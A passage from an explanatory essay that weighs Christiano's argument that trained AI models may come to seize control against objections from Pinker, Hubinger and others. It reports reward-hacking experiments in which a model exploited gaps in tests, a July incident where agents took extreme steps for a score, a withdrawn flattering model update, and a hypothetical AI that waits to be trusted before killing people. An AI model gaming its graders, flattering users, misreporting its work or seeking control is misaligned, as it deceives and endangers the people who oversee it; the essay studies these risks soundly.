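The evidence supports some parts of this argument better than others. Beigi's experiment shows that training can teach a model to recognise and exploit a gap in its tests, and the July incident shows that capable agents will sometimes take extreme steps for a score. No experiment described here shows a model seeking lasting control over people. To get from these findings to models taking control, Christiano has to assume that more capable models will find that having control serves their goals, and that they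 will be able to take it before anyone corrects them.

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts forecasts of this kind. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) replies to the writer Scott Alexander and a scenario in which a superintelligent AI waits until people trust it and then kills them. Pinker accepts in the subtitle of *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that the dangers of AI are real, but suggests that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, summarises one of Pinker's objections as the claim that intelligence is a mechanism and not an elixir. Getting better at solving problems, such as mazes, doesn't give a system a wish for power. Another objection is that numerical odds of extinction are "moods with decimal points".

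The second objection also applies to Christiano's numbers. Neither the coin flip nor the 10% comes from a calculation that someone else could check, and the experiments on reward hacking don't provide one. The first objection is weaker against Christiano than against someone who thinks that intelligence alone makes a system want power, because Christiano's worry starts with what training rewards, and the agents in July had learned to care about how a program would score them. But Christiano still has to answer Pinker's point, because an interest in scores is a narrow motive that a model could satisfy by cheating on a test, without wanting anything further.

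Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, holds a position between the two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Hubinger judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about later ones. Hubinger wrote this before the July incident, but that incident involved one company's agents in an unusual evaluation, so it doesn't refute a judgement about most models.

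A more practical reply to Christiano is that developers can improve their graders. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and the complete tests in Beigi's experiment nearly stopped the cheating. Christiano partly agrees. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel's summary, but doesn't think any single current method has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

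Their disagreement with the more hopeful view depends largely on what happens when nobody can build the better grader. Beigi and colleagues could correct their model because a complete set of tests can check the answers to programming problems. OpenAI could recognise flattery once people had seen enough of it. But a person judging a long research project, or a plan whose results take years to appear, may have only the model's own account to go on. The reward would then depend on how convincing that account is.
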